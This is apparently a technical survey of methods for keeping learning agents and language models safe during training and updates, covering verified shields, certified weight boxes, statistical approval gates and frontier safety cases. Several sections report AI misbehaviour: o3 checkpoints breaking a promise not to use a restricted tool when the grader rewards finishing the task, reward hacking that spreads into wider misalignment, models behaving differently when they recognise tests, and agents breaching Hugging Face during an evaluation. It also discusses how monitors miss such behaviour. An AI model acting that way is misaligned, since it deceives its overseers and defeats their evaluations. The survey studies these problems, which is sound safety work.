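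Verification during training remains unsolved outside small, well-understood environments. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that training first and verifying afterwards is brittle for agents that must keep adapting. Delgrange adds that existing methods that verify during learning need an accurate model or fully known dynamics, or else don't scale. Delgrange proposes that an agent learn a model that a verifier can analyse, track how reliable the model is in each part of the environment, and reject updates when the safety margin becomes too small. The paper is a research agenda, with no algorithm or experiments yet.

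### Updates in the middle of an episode

Proving each policy safe separately is not enough if an update can take effect mid-episode, as the switch from policy A to policy B on the fork showed. The new policy's proof must also cover every state in which the update could take effect. The repaired tree moves the robot forward at or below 7 and back above 7. Suppose training replaces it with a tree that moves the robot back at or below 6 and forward above 6. Both trees pass verification for starting positions between 4 and 6, the second because it keeps moving the robot back. But if the update arrives when the first tree has taken the robot to 7.5, the second tree moves it to 8.5.

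The switch is safe at any moment if both policies share one safe invariant. REVEL's gradient updates meet this condition because they change only the network and leave g and φ fixed. Replacing the shield may not meet it, because the projection step searches for a symbolic policy that imitates h well, and that policy's invariant need not contain every state in the old one. If the agent is outside the new invariant when the change is due, it should keep the old shield until it enters the new invariant or the episode ends. A reset always makes the change possible, since both invariants contain the initial states.

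For a method like VESPA, the verifier can test a mid-episode switch by starting from every state the old policy could have reached, not just the usual starting states. In the example, these are positions 4 to 8, and the second tree correctly fails verification. If several updates can occur in one episode, each analysis must start from all the states that the previous one found reachable. This set cannot shrink until the next reset, so each new policy must be safe from at least as many states as the one before it.

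## Limiting updates so that a safety proof carries over

A developer can also verify, before the updates begin, that every policy in a set is safe. The agent can then keep learning within that set without new proofs. REVEL does this on a small scale when it adjusts a symbolic policy inside a verified box of parameters. For a neural network, the difficulty is finding a set that a verifier can handle and that still leaves the agent something to learn.

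### A certified box of weights

*SafeAdapt*, an April 2026 method, deals with an agent that has learned one task safely (the source task) and must now learn another (the downstream task). It guarantees that the policy stays safe on the source task during and after the second round of training. The method has four steps:

1. The developer labels a state-action pair unsafe if the action has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step. This takes a rule such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe", but not the full transition probabilities. A state with at least one unsafe action is called safety-critical.
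2. A program checks that the trained policy prefers a safe action in every safety-critical state.
3. The program gives each weight of the network an interval centred on its current value. It widens the intervals as far as it can while still proving that every combination of weights inside them prefers a safe action in every safety-critical state. Together the intervals form a box.
4. The agent trains on the downstream task with PPO. After each gradient step, the program clips the weights, which means that it moves any weight outside its interval back to the nearest end.

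The third step is bound propagation, but here the weights vary and the input is one known state, whereas the earlier examples fixed the weights and let the input vary over a region.

Suppose a network with two weights, u and v, controls the agent on the fork in l and r. Its score for action a minus its score for action b is u + v in l and u − v in r, and the agent is safe if this difference is positive in l and negative in r. Training has produced u = 0 and v = 3. If u can change by up to h₁ and v by up to h₂, the difference is at least 3 − h₁ − h₂ in l and at most −3 + h₁ + h₂ in r. Any box with h₁ + h₂ below 3 is therefore safe, and the largest has both half-widths just under 1.5. The box leaves out many safe policies, such as u = 0 and v = 10, because the safe region is a wedge and the box has to fit inside it.

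Widening the intervals by gradient steps requires a smooth condition, but the most probable action is either safe or unsafe. *SafeAdapt* therefore uses the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions and their total probability is above M/(M + 1), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(M + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. The most probable action must then be safe. This condition is stricter than necessary. For example, a policy that gives its one safe action a probability of 25% and each of four unsafe actions 18.75% fails the test, which requires more than 50%, even though the safe action is the most probable.

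In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) developed the box method for neural networks in general. They warn that interval bounds loosen as networks get deeper and wider, and that the intervals in the early layers contribute most to this. In a deep network, the box can therefore leave the early layers almost no room to change, so that only the last layers can learn.

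They also found that the largest box isn't always the most useful. As the search continued, it enlarged the box by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affected the output, while leaving the weights that mattered for the next task almost no room to change. The boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early in the search. They therefore save several boxes during the search and train within whichever one suits the new task. If the agent has to stay safe on several old tasks, its weights must lie in all their boxes at once, so each new task can only reduce the range of weights available for learning.

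### The box on the fork

The agent now has a separate parameter for each state, θ₀ for s₀, θₗ for l and θᵣ for r. In each state, it takes action a if that state's parameter is positive and b if it is negative. The unsafe pairs are b in l and a in r. Neither action in s₀ leads directly to a crash, so s₀ is not safety-critical.

Policy A fails the second step because it would take action a in r, and the check covers r even though policy A never reaches it. The developer has to correct that choice first. Suppose the corrected policy has θ₀ = 2, θₗ = 3 and θᵣ = −3. The box then allows any θₗ between 0 and 6, any θᵣ between −6 and 0, and any θ₀, so updates can change the choice in s₀ but not the choices in l and r.

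If the route through l becomes slow, the agent can learn to go through r by lowering θ₀ below zero. If an update would move θₗ from 0.4 to −0.3, clipping returns it to just above zero, and the agent still takes action a in l. Every policy the agent passes through while learning is safe when frozen. Updating in the middle of an episode is also safe, because all the policies in the box make the same choice in l and the same choice in r. The same is true of any certified box on the source task, because the proof covers every safety-critical state, not just those a particular policy visits. It therefore doesn't matter which policy from the box brought the agent to its current state.

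The box depends on how the network's parameters determine its actions. If a single parameter controls the action in all three states, every policy takes an unsafe action in either l or r, so no box exists.

### Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

The experiments used two small gridworlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, and in Poisoned Apple, it must collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones. The positions of the holes and apples differ between the old and new tasks. The experiments compared *SafeAdapt* with ordinary PPO and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard way to stop a network forgetting. EWC penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task, but a large enough reward on the new task can outweigh the penalty. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

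| Environment | Method | Safety-critical states with a safe choice | Safe episodes, source task | Reward, source task | Reward, downstream task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | PPO | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | PPO | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

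On Frozen Lake, EWC kept the right choice in 94% of the safety-critical states, yet the agent fell into a hole in 40% of its episodes. SafeAdapt prevented these falls and still learned the second task perfectly. Poisoned Apple is weaker evidence, because no agent ate a poisoned apple on the source task under any method. The other methods' mistakes were in states their agents didn't visit, so they would matter only if an episode started somewhere else or a later update changed the route.

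The constraint began to cost something on larger lakes. On an 8-by-8 grid with a different arrangement of holes, SafeAdapt kept perfect safety on the source task and succeeded on the second task 88% of the time, while PPO and EWC always succeeded. EWC completed only 12% of its source-task episodes safely. (These percentages fit seven and one out of eight runs better than any count out of the stated ten, so some runs may be missing.)

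### What the certificate covers

The certificate gives every-policy safety with a tolerance of zero, but only for the source task and only if the agent always takes its most probable action (greedy action selection).

If clipping leaves θₗ at 0.1 and the agent samples its actions from its policy, it takes action a in l only 52.5% of the time and crashes on nearly half of its visits there. PPO samples actions this way during training, so the certificate wouldn't cover ordinary PPO training even on the source task.

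The method protects what the agent has already learned, which is valuable if the agent must still do its old job. But the agent trains on the downstream task, where the holes are in different places, and the proof does not guarantee that it will avoid them, either while it learns or when it follows the final policy.

The labels also account only for the next step. In the cliff example, a shield would rule out the action that brings the car to the last square too fast to stop, but the labels don't mark that action as unsafe. Every action from there is unsafe, and SafeAdapt requires at least one safe action in every safety-critical state, so it can't produce a certificate for this problem. The paper proposes taking the labels from a shield, but that would require a model of the environment, which the current method doesn't need.

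### Capping the change in action probabilities

Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, limit the action probabilities and not the weights. They need no labels and no model, only a base policy that has already been through many test episodes. A new policy may make any action at most α times as likely as it is under the base policy:

π_new(a | s) ≤ α · π_base(a | s), for every state s and action a

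To see what this guarantees, write out the probability of one particular episode of T steps. It is the probability of the initial state multiplied by two factors for each step:

P(episode) = P(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · … · π(aₜ | sₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), with t = T − 1 in the last step

Changing the policy leaves the initial state and the environment's factors p as they were. Each of the T policy factors can grow by at most α, so the whole episode becomes at most α^T times as likely. This is true of every episode, including every unsafe one. Adding up the unsafe episodes gives

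P_new(unsafe) ≤ α^T · P_base(unsafe)

Suppose the base policy has a risk of 0.0001 per episode and α = 1.1. Over 50 steps the factor is 117, and the bound is about 1.2%. Over 100 steps the factor is 13,781, so the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. To guarantee that the risk at most doubles over an episode of 1,000 steps, α would have to be below 1.0007.

The exponent counts environment steps, not learning steps. Because the cap is always relative to the base policy rather than the previous one, the bound is the same after a thousand updates as after one. The derivation doesn't assume that one policy acts throughout the episode, so it still holds if an update arrives halfway through. During training, Cloete and colleagues always project the policy back under the cap before the agent acts with it, and the cap includes the policy's random choices. Each training episode therefore has the same bound,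 exploration included, though the risks of successive episodes still add up. In this respect the guarantee is broader than SafeAdapt's.

The bound is usually far too high because it allows for the case in which every step of every unsafe episode becomes more likely by the full factor α. But the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so making some actions more likely makes others less likely.

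In the experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. About 10,000 test episodes gave an upper limit of 0.9% on the base policy's failure rate, with very high confidence. With no failures, the limit would have been about 0.16%, so some episodes must have failed. To keep T small, Cloete and colleagues made the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and cut the episodes to 21 steps. Even so, the bound reached 100% at an α of about 1.25. Over the same range, 1,000 test episodes at each setting gave an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 2.5%.

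The improvement available under a useful bound was small. At α = 1.12, where the bound is about 10%, the average length of a successful episode fell from 14.0 steps to 13.7. At α = 100, where the bound is meaningless, a policy trained under the cap finished 14.3% faster than the base policy, and its measured limit was still about 2.5%. This suggests that training under the cap teaches the policy to stay safe, but the only support for this conclusion comes from the tests.

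The base policy must also be somewhat random. On the fork, policy A never takes action b, and α times zero is zero, so the policy cannot change. From a base policy with p = 0.99, an α of 1.1 lets the probability of b rise from 1% to 1.1%. The crash probability then rises from 1.98% to 2.18%, and the bound is 2.40%. The bound is quite close for this two-step episode, but the policy can hardly change.

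### Two earlier approaches

Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, was an early attempt to keep every policy within a limit during training. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, choose each new policy from a small neighbourhood of the old one, called a trust region. Among the policies there, CPO picks the one with the best estimated reward whose estimated cost stays within a limit d. The estimate uses the states that the old policy visits, so the new policy's true cost may be higher. Achiam and colleagues prove that it is at most

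d + √(2D) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where D is the size of the trust region, γ the discount factor, and ε a measure of how much the new policy's choices can change the expected cost in any one state.

The last term can be very large. With D = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is 140. If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Achiam and colleagues also describe an exact update that would keep every policy within the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical. Their algorithm approximates the trust-region version, and when a bad step breaks the limit, it takes a recovery step aimed only at reducing the cost.

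In the CPO paper's simulations, CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, while a standard alternative often exceeded the limit and stabilized only at the end. This improved the policies produced during training. But the limit applies to expected cost, and the REVEL experiments showed that many individual violations can remain.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that gradually expands a safe region of states, rather than weights. The agent starts with a small region from which its policy provably returns to a target, and it collects data only inside the region. The data improve a statistical model of the dynamics, and a verifier can then prove that a larger region is safe. Suppose a drone can resist a wind of 2 metres per second. If the model can only establish that the wind at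 some location is at most 3 metres per second, the region must exclude that location. Once more data have lowered that limit to 1.5, the region can include it. This approach covers exploration, which SafeAdapt does not, but its guarantee depends on the model's error limits being correct.

### Approving updates by testing them

When no proof is available, a developer can test each proposed policy and adopt it only if it passes. But a bad policy can pass by luck, and the chance of at least one wrong approval grows with the number of updates, just as the chance of an accident grows with the number of episodes. If each of 100 approvals independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is about 37%.

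Medical software faces the same problem. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed a framework in which manufacturers describe in advance how their learning software will change and how they will keep it safe, according to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020). Performance can decline gradually over a series of approved updates, which is known as bio-creep. If a rule accepts any version that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the last, twenty approvals can lower accuracy by twenty points, even though each looks reasonable on its own. In simulations, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, found that bio-creep happened regularly under policies without a guaranteed error rate. Policies that controlled errors over the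 whole series of approvals limited bio-creep and still approved most of the useful changes.

The remedy is an error budget. The developer decides how large the chance of even one bad approval may be, say 5%, and divides it among the tests. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, suggest giving test number k the share

δₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

With δ = 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83%, and the hundredth 0.0005%. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), the intermediate terms cancel when the shares are added, so even infinitely many tests use up no more than δ. As with the risks of successive episodes, the total risk is at most the sum of the shares. The guarantee therefore holds even if the tests are dependent, as long as each test's chance of error, given everything that happened before, stays within its share. Failed tests use up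 their shares too, because otherwise a developer could keep trying until something passed.

Stricter tests need more data, but the amount grows slowly. To show that a policy crashes in fewer than 1% of its episodes, the first test needs 368 episodes without a crash and the hundredth needs 1,216.

Running a candidate policy to find out whether it crashes is harmless in a simulator, but in the real world it can cause the crashes it is meant to prevent. Safe policy improvement, a line of work that goes back to Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), avoids running the candidate by reusing the old policy's data. It weights each recorded episode by how much more or less likely that episode would be under the candidate. Suppose the policy with p = 0.9 has run 1,000 episodes on the fork and crashed in 180. Each of those crashes would be 0.528 times as likely under a candidate with p = 0.95,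 so together they count as 95 crashes. This gives an estimate of 9.5%, which is the candidate's true crash rate.

The method adopts the candidate only if a conservative bound on its performance is good enough. Otherwise it returns "no solution found" and keeps the old policy. It has the same weakness as SPoRt. The weight of an episode is a product of T ratios, so a few records can dominate the estimate when episodes are long. Data from policy A also contain no examples of action b, so they can't be used to estimate how a policy that uses b would perform.

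### Tests that allow for a learner's choices

Ordinary statistical tests assume a sample size fixed in advance and data from a source that doesn't change. A learning agent breaks the first assumption because its controller checks the results after every round and stops when they look good. Checking a standard two-sided test at ten evenly spaced points and stopping at the first positive result raises its false positive rate from 5% to about 19%. The agent breaks the second assumption because its earlier results determine which policies it proposes next and which data those policies generate. The 2020 paper on medical updates notes that earlier methods for controlling errors over a series of approvals also assume identically distributed data over the entire period.

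Anytime-valid tests avoid the first problem and part of the second. One kind works like a series of bets. The tester starts with 1 unit of money and runs the candidate and the current policy on each task. X is the candidate's score minus the current policy's, and lies between −1 and 1. After each task, the tester multiplies the money by 1 + λX, where λ is the fraction staked. If the candidate is no better than the current policy, no bet has a positive expected return, whatever happened before. The money is then a non-negative supermartingale, like the certificates in an earlier section, so by the same inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/δₖ is at most δₖ. The tester can therefore check the total after every task and stop at any time.

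Under a 5% budget, the money must grow from 1 to at least 40 for the first approval. With half of it staked each time, this takes ten wins in a row, which bring it to 57.7, since nine bring it only to 38.4. The hundredth approval requires 202,000, which takes 31 wins in a row.

Wu and colleagues used an error budget when training an image classifier. The first candidate was 11.9 percentage points more accurate than its predecessor on fresh test images, so the system adopted it and continued training from there. The next candidate scored 0.43 points higher than the existing model during development but 0.02 points lower on a fresh sample, so the system kept the existing model.

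In one set of their simulations, an error budget reduced the share of runs with at least one bad approval to at most 0.2%, from between 3.35% and 3.95% when each update was tested at a fixed 5% level. But nearly all the errors it prevented were approvals of updates that made no difference, and the systems with a budget ended up performing slightly worse because they had rejected more good updates. By the tenth test, the chance of detecting a small real improvement with at most 512 observations had dropped from 29% to under 5%. The theorem controls only the average score that the developer chose to measure, and Wu and colleagues state that it places no limit on catastrophic losses. A policy that usually does better but occasionally crashes could pass unless the score penalizes crashes heavily.

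### Self-evolving agents

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds such a gate into an agent that repairs software. The agent's language model is frozen, but the agent can change the model's instructions, tools and step limits, as well as a small component that chooses between strategies. When the agent proposes a change to its instructions or step limits, the gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds. It computes a lower confidence bound on the improvement and subtracts a correction for the change in data that the edit causes. If the result is too low, the agent keeps the old version.

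The budget has to last for an unknown number of edits, so Sengupta gives edit number k a share proportional to 1/[k log²(k + 1)]. These terms sum to about 3.39 over all k, so the formula divides by that number; dividing by 2 would use 169% of the budget.

The weak point is the correction, which depends on how strongly an edit changes the data the agent later sees. Sengupta sets this number by hand because no method can estimate it with a guarantee during operation. The individual tests have proofs, but Sengupta calls it an open conjecture that they still control errors when the agent produces both the edits and the data.

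The experiments, which used 52 real software problems, don't settle it either. When the gate ran alone, it accepted no edits, so the agent kept its original configuration throughout. It solved 36 problems, the highest score in the comparison, while a control run of the same configuration solved 29. The difference of seven can only be chance. The complete system solved 34, and the paper credits its methods with the gain of five over the control, but that gain is smaller than the difference between the two runs of the original configuration. The complete system also ran without the gate, because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes and the other components together took seven minutes.

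A gate can keep its error guarantee by approving no updates, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent improves. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the resources needed for verification and evaluation limit how far an agent can improve under such a rule. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test can supply only a bounded amount of evidence and the error budget is finite, the expected number of approvals is also finite, so the agent eventually stops changing. A developer can avoid this limit by collecting more evidence for each later update, but resetting the error budget would give up the guarantee over the agent's whole lifetime.

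## Language models: testing a checkpoint and overseeing a training run

No proof of the kinds described so far covers a frontier language model, one of the most capable models of its time. SEVerA comes closest, but it proves properties of the program around a model, not of the model itself. Developers instead test checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. OpenAI has also proposed written safety arguments for whole training runs. A checkpoint is a frozen policy, but the policy changes during a training run, so evidence about one may not cover the other, as with the agents on the fork.

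### What carries over from the formal picture

A language model's weights and sampling settings define its policy. Each token or tool call is an environment step, and each gradient update is a learning step. In principle, a checkpoint induces a Markov chain whose states consist of the text so far and the condition of everything the model can affect. Nobody can build this chain, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token texts, and no transition function describes how users, websites and other programs will respond.

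Language models also lack a defined set of unsafe states. A program can easily check whether an agent has fallen off a cliff, but whether a model has misled its user depends on what the text means and on facts outside it. Developers often have a second model score the transcripts, but the result is then no more reliable than that model's scoring.

The differences between the three safety properties also apply to language models, because they require only a changing policy whose actions have consequences. Ordinary statistics apply too, so 3,000 test episodes without a failure support a failure rate below one in a thousand for that checkpoint and that mix of prompts. SPoRt's cap on action probabilities also needs no model of the environment, but over a 1,000-token answer, a useful bound would allow almost no change to the policy.

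A sandbox, an isolated environment in which a model's code runs, works somewhat like a shield, since it limits what the model can do whatever its weights are. But developers don't derive sandboxes from a complete model of the software inside them, so they can't prove a sandbox safe with the induction used for shields.

Safety during learning matters for language models mainly because frontier models now run code and use tools during training and testing, rather than only producing text that nobody acts on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, which shows that an evaluation can cause the harm it is meant to measure. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could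 execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and restored the work case by case.

### Reward-seeking along one training run

The clearest evidence that safety-relevant behaviour changes within one training run comes from OpenAI's o3, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues compared checkpoints from a run that trained o3's capabilities without any safety training. They describe the comparison in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) and give the full results in their paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

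They measured reward-seeking, a model's tendency to act on its estimate of what its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that follows the developers' intentions. Likewise, in the fork, no number of episodes from s₀ can distinguish policy A from a corrected policy that would take the right action in r.

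Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader's preference against someone else's. They made two copies of a checkpoint and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards a feature f while the developer prefers its opposite. The other copy's documents stated the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce f:

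grader gap = rate of f when the grader rewards f − rate of f when the grader rewards the opposite

In both cases, the developer wants the opposite of what the grader rewards. The gap is positive if the model follows the grader and negative if it follows the developer. The preferences were not stated directly in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise the prompt as a test.

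In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needs the tool to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 samples, so sampling error can't explain the growth of the gap. The right-hand rates show how an ordinary test could mislead. A developer who tested both checkpoints only when the model believed that the grader rewards honesty would see broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and conclude that training had made the model more honest, even though broken promises more than doubled under the opposite belief.

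A second honesty task, about falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern, as did coding style choices unrelated to safety, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour trended upwards during the run, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set the developer against the user, or either of them against a fictional EU regulation, so the model had become more responsive to graders in particular.

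The results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which also had safety training. The measurements also come from modified copies of the checkpoint, because training on the documents adds learning steps. With the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below the checkpoint's original rate, possibly because they drew attention to honesty. Comparing two copies removes much of this problem, because an effect common to both cancels out.

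Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tests. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Another model with weaker cheating habits had a much smaller gap, as expected.

Reading a model's written reasoning can miss reward-seeking, although it would be simpler. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any such reasoning in the text. Højmark and colleagues recommend auditing checkpoints during training as well as after deployment. These audits would still miss the many policies that a run produces between saved checkpoints.

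### Why a trait can spread during training

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four training games with such flaws. Language models trained on them often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

As Højmark and colleagues note, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that training on overt reward hacking also increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training. In churn, an update based on one state also changes the policy in others, but here the changes have a common direction. A developer who tests only for the exploit could miss most of the damage. Developers can partly prevent the spread by wording the training prompts to allow the exploit, which reduces the conflict between what is intended and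 what is rewarded.

*Physics of RL* analyses a mathematical toy model and suggests why training might favour a general trait over narrower habits. It hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if reward-seeking reasoning is rare at first.

A simpler calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose each training environment has its own habit that earns reward only there, and this habit starts out 100 times as likely as the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Each update doubles the weight of both the general strategy and the habit for that environment. After ten updates in a single environment, the ratio is still 100 to 1. If the ten updates are instead spread over ten environments, each local habit doubles only once, while the general strategy doubles ten times because it earns reward everywhere. Each local habit's weight grows from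 100 to 200 and the general strategy's from 1 to 1,024, so the general strategy is now about five times as likely as any one local habit. The calculation assumes that what the model learns about graders in one environment transfers fully to the others, which may not happen in real training.

This mechanism would fit the trend in o3, but the o3 experiment did not vary training diversity, so it doesn't test the explanation.

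In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the research group Geodesic studies how the starting model affects the result of reinforcement learning, and describes "rich-get-richer dynamics" in which training amplifies tendencies that are already common. If that is right, evaluating the model before reinforcement learning gives some information about where training will lead. Later evaluations are still necessary because a strategy that starts out rare can still take over.

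### Making a case for a training run

Engineers in other industries use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define these as organised arguments, built to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to release for a particular use. This definition suits a frozen policy, but a safety case for a training run has to cover policies that don't exist yet.

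AI companies' published safety policies typically schedule evaluations before deployment, during training and after deployment, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These evaluations give evidence about the checkpoints tested, but a developer also needs a reason to think that the run can safely continue past the latest one.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller ones. On September 28 it published guidelines for such decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article on the guidelines, the requirement also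 applies before a run starts, and the documentation must cover three areas:

- Alignment training: the team reviews its training data, improves its graders, and finds and repairs environments that reward cheating. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response.
- Containment: several layers of security protect both the sandboxes and the research systems that host them, and staff keep testing them for weaknesses. The company stores records of the agents' interactions in a form that nobody can alter.
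- Monitoring: automated systems must catch a high proportion of known kinds of misaligned behaviour, and staff must respond to high-priority alerts within a set time.

Containment, like a shield, doesn't rely on the policy. Alignment training concerns the learning rule and the rewards, so an argument based on it is closer to a convergence argument. It gives reasons to expect good policies but doesn't rule out bad ones during training. Monitoring, like runtime verification, applies to the one run that takes place, but the monitors have no formal property to check.

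Someone other than the safety case's author looks for flaws in its argument, assesses the risk independently and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run are also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it.

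A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company must begin a prepared plan to pause every affected run. Under the second rule, the safety case holds only while its assumptions do, much as a proof in Fulton and Platzer's work stops applying when their monitor detects that the physical model is wrong.

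Under the rules OpenAI described in August, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. An agent that took one action every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour, so the containment has to hold without help from the monitors until someone intervenes.

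Monitors also miss incidents. If a monitor has a 95% chance of catching each incident, independently of the others, it has only an 8% chance of catching all of 50 incidents. It may do much worse on unanticipated kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI estimates that monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

Pausing a run stops further updates and actions, but some effects may already have spread. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese news report, adds that the company should be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models. In the larger system (s, θ, D), restoring an earlier checkpoint resets the parameters θ but not the data D. If the misaligned model wrote some of that data, later policies can still learn from it. After a serious incident, researchers must also look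 for the cause in the training process, and the company must publish the findings.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability. An engineer can calculate the load on a wing from a tested physical model, but formal analysis has no comparable model for predicting a language model's behaviour from its training. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and it expects them to change. For now, a safety case of this kind records the best available reasons for continuing and makes named people responsible for the decision, but it does not put a proven limit on the risk.

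### Models that go on learning after release

Most deployed language models have fixed weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. A government institute's test report on such a model still applies to the model that users receive. If the weights keep changing during use, users soon have a model that nobody tested.

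The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from whether users accept its suggestions. It passes its safety tests and goes into service. Over six months, it learns about software vulnerabilities from security researchers with legitimate questions. Some users object when it refuses a request, many with good reason, so it gradually learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise the style of a formal evaluation and behave more cautiously there. None of this requires an attacker, and each change makes the original safety report less accurate.

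A model that adapts by looking up documents or saved notes keeps the same weights, so it remains the same policy. The Oxford article points out that someone can delete a harmful document. But saved notes change the state in which a conversation starts. An evaluation that starts from an empty memory may not cover an assistant with six months of notes, just as a proof applies only to its set of initial states.

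Providers can keep their updates discrete by collecting feedback while the released version stays frozen, training a candidate separately, and releasing it only if it passes evaluation. According to the Oxford article, an evaluation remains valid until the next discrete update, when evaluators can test again. A developer could update a robot in the same way with VESPA, using proof instead of testing. Keeping updates discrete is a good solution as long as providers evaluate every version before releasing it.

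Testing each checkpoint before release stops working when updates arrive faster than evaluations can finish. Cursor Tab, the code-completion system from the first section, releases a new version every one and a half to two hours. If a full evaluation took a week, between 84 and 112 new versions would come out before the first one's results were ready. A short automated test might fit into each cycle, but tests by outside experts would not. The provider can slow its updates down, but it would lose some of the benefit of learning from users.

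Giving each user separate weights would cause a similar problem even if updates were infrequent. A million users would require a million evaluations after a single round of updates, and testing only a sample would leave most versions untested.

Discrete updates are also vulnerable to the bio-creep seen in medical software. Suppose the assistant refuses 99% of harmful requests at first, and this share falls by 0.2 percentage points a day. A daily test with 1,000 requests would rarely detect a difference from the day before, but a comparison with the original release would usually reveal the decline within about ten days. Evaluators should therefore compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor, and can use anytime-valid tests to control errors over many approvals.

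More frequent testing doesn't help if the tests become training data. The Oxford article warns that a model that learns from its evaluations may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. Keeping test conversations out of the training data removes the most direct way for this to happen, but it would not remove a tendency the model already had. The late o3 checkpoint would have looked honest in any test it associated with a grader who rewards honesty.

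One of the article's proposals, a drift bound, would require a new evaluation whenever the model moved too far from the tested version. Choosing that distance is difficult. SafeAdapt can certify a box of weights because its networks are small and its developer can label every unsafe action. Without such a proof, a small change in a language model's weights might still alter an important behaviour, and its outputs might change little on average but greatly on a few dangerous requests.

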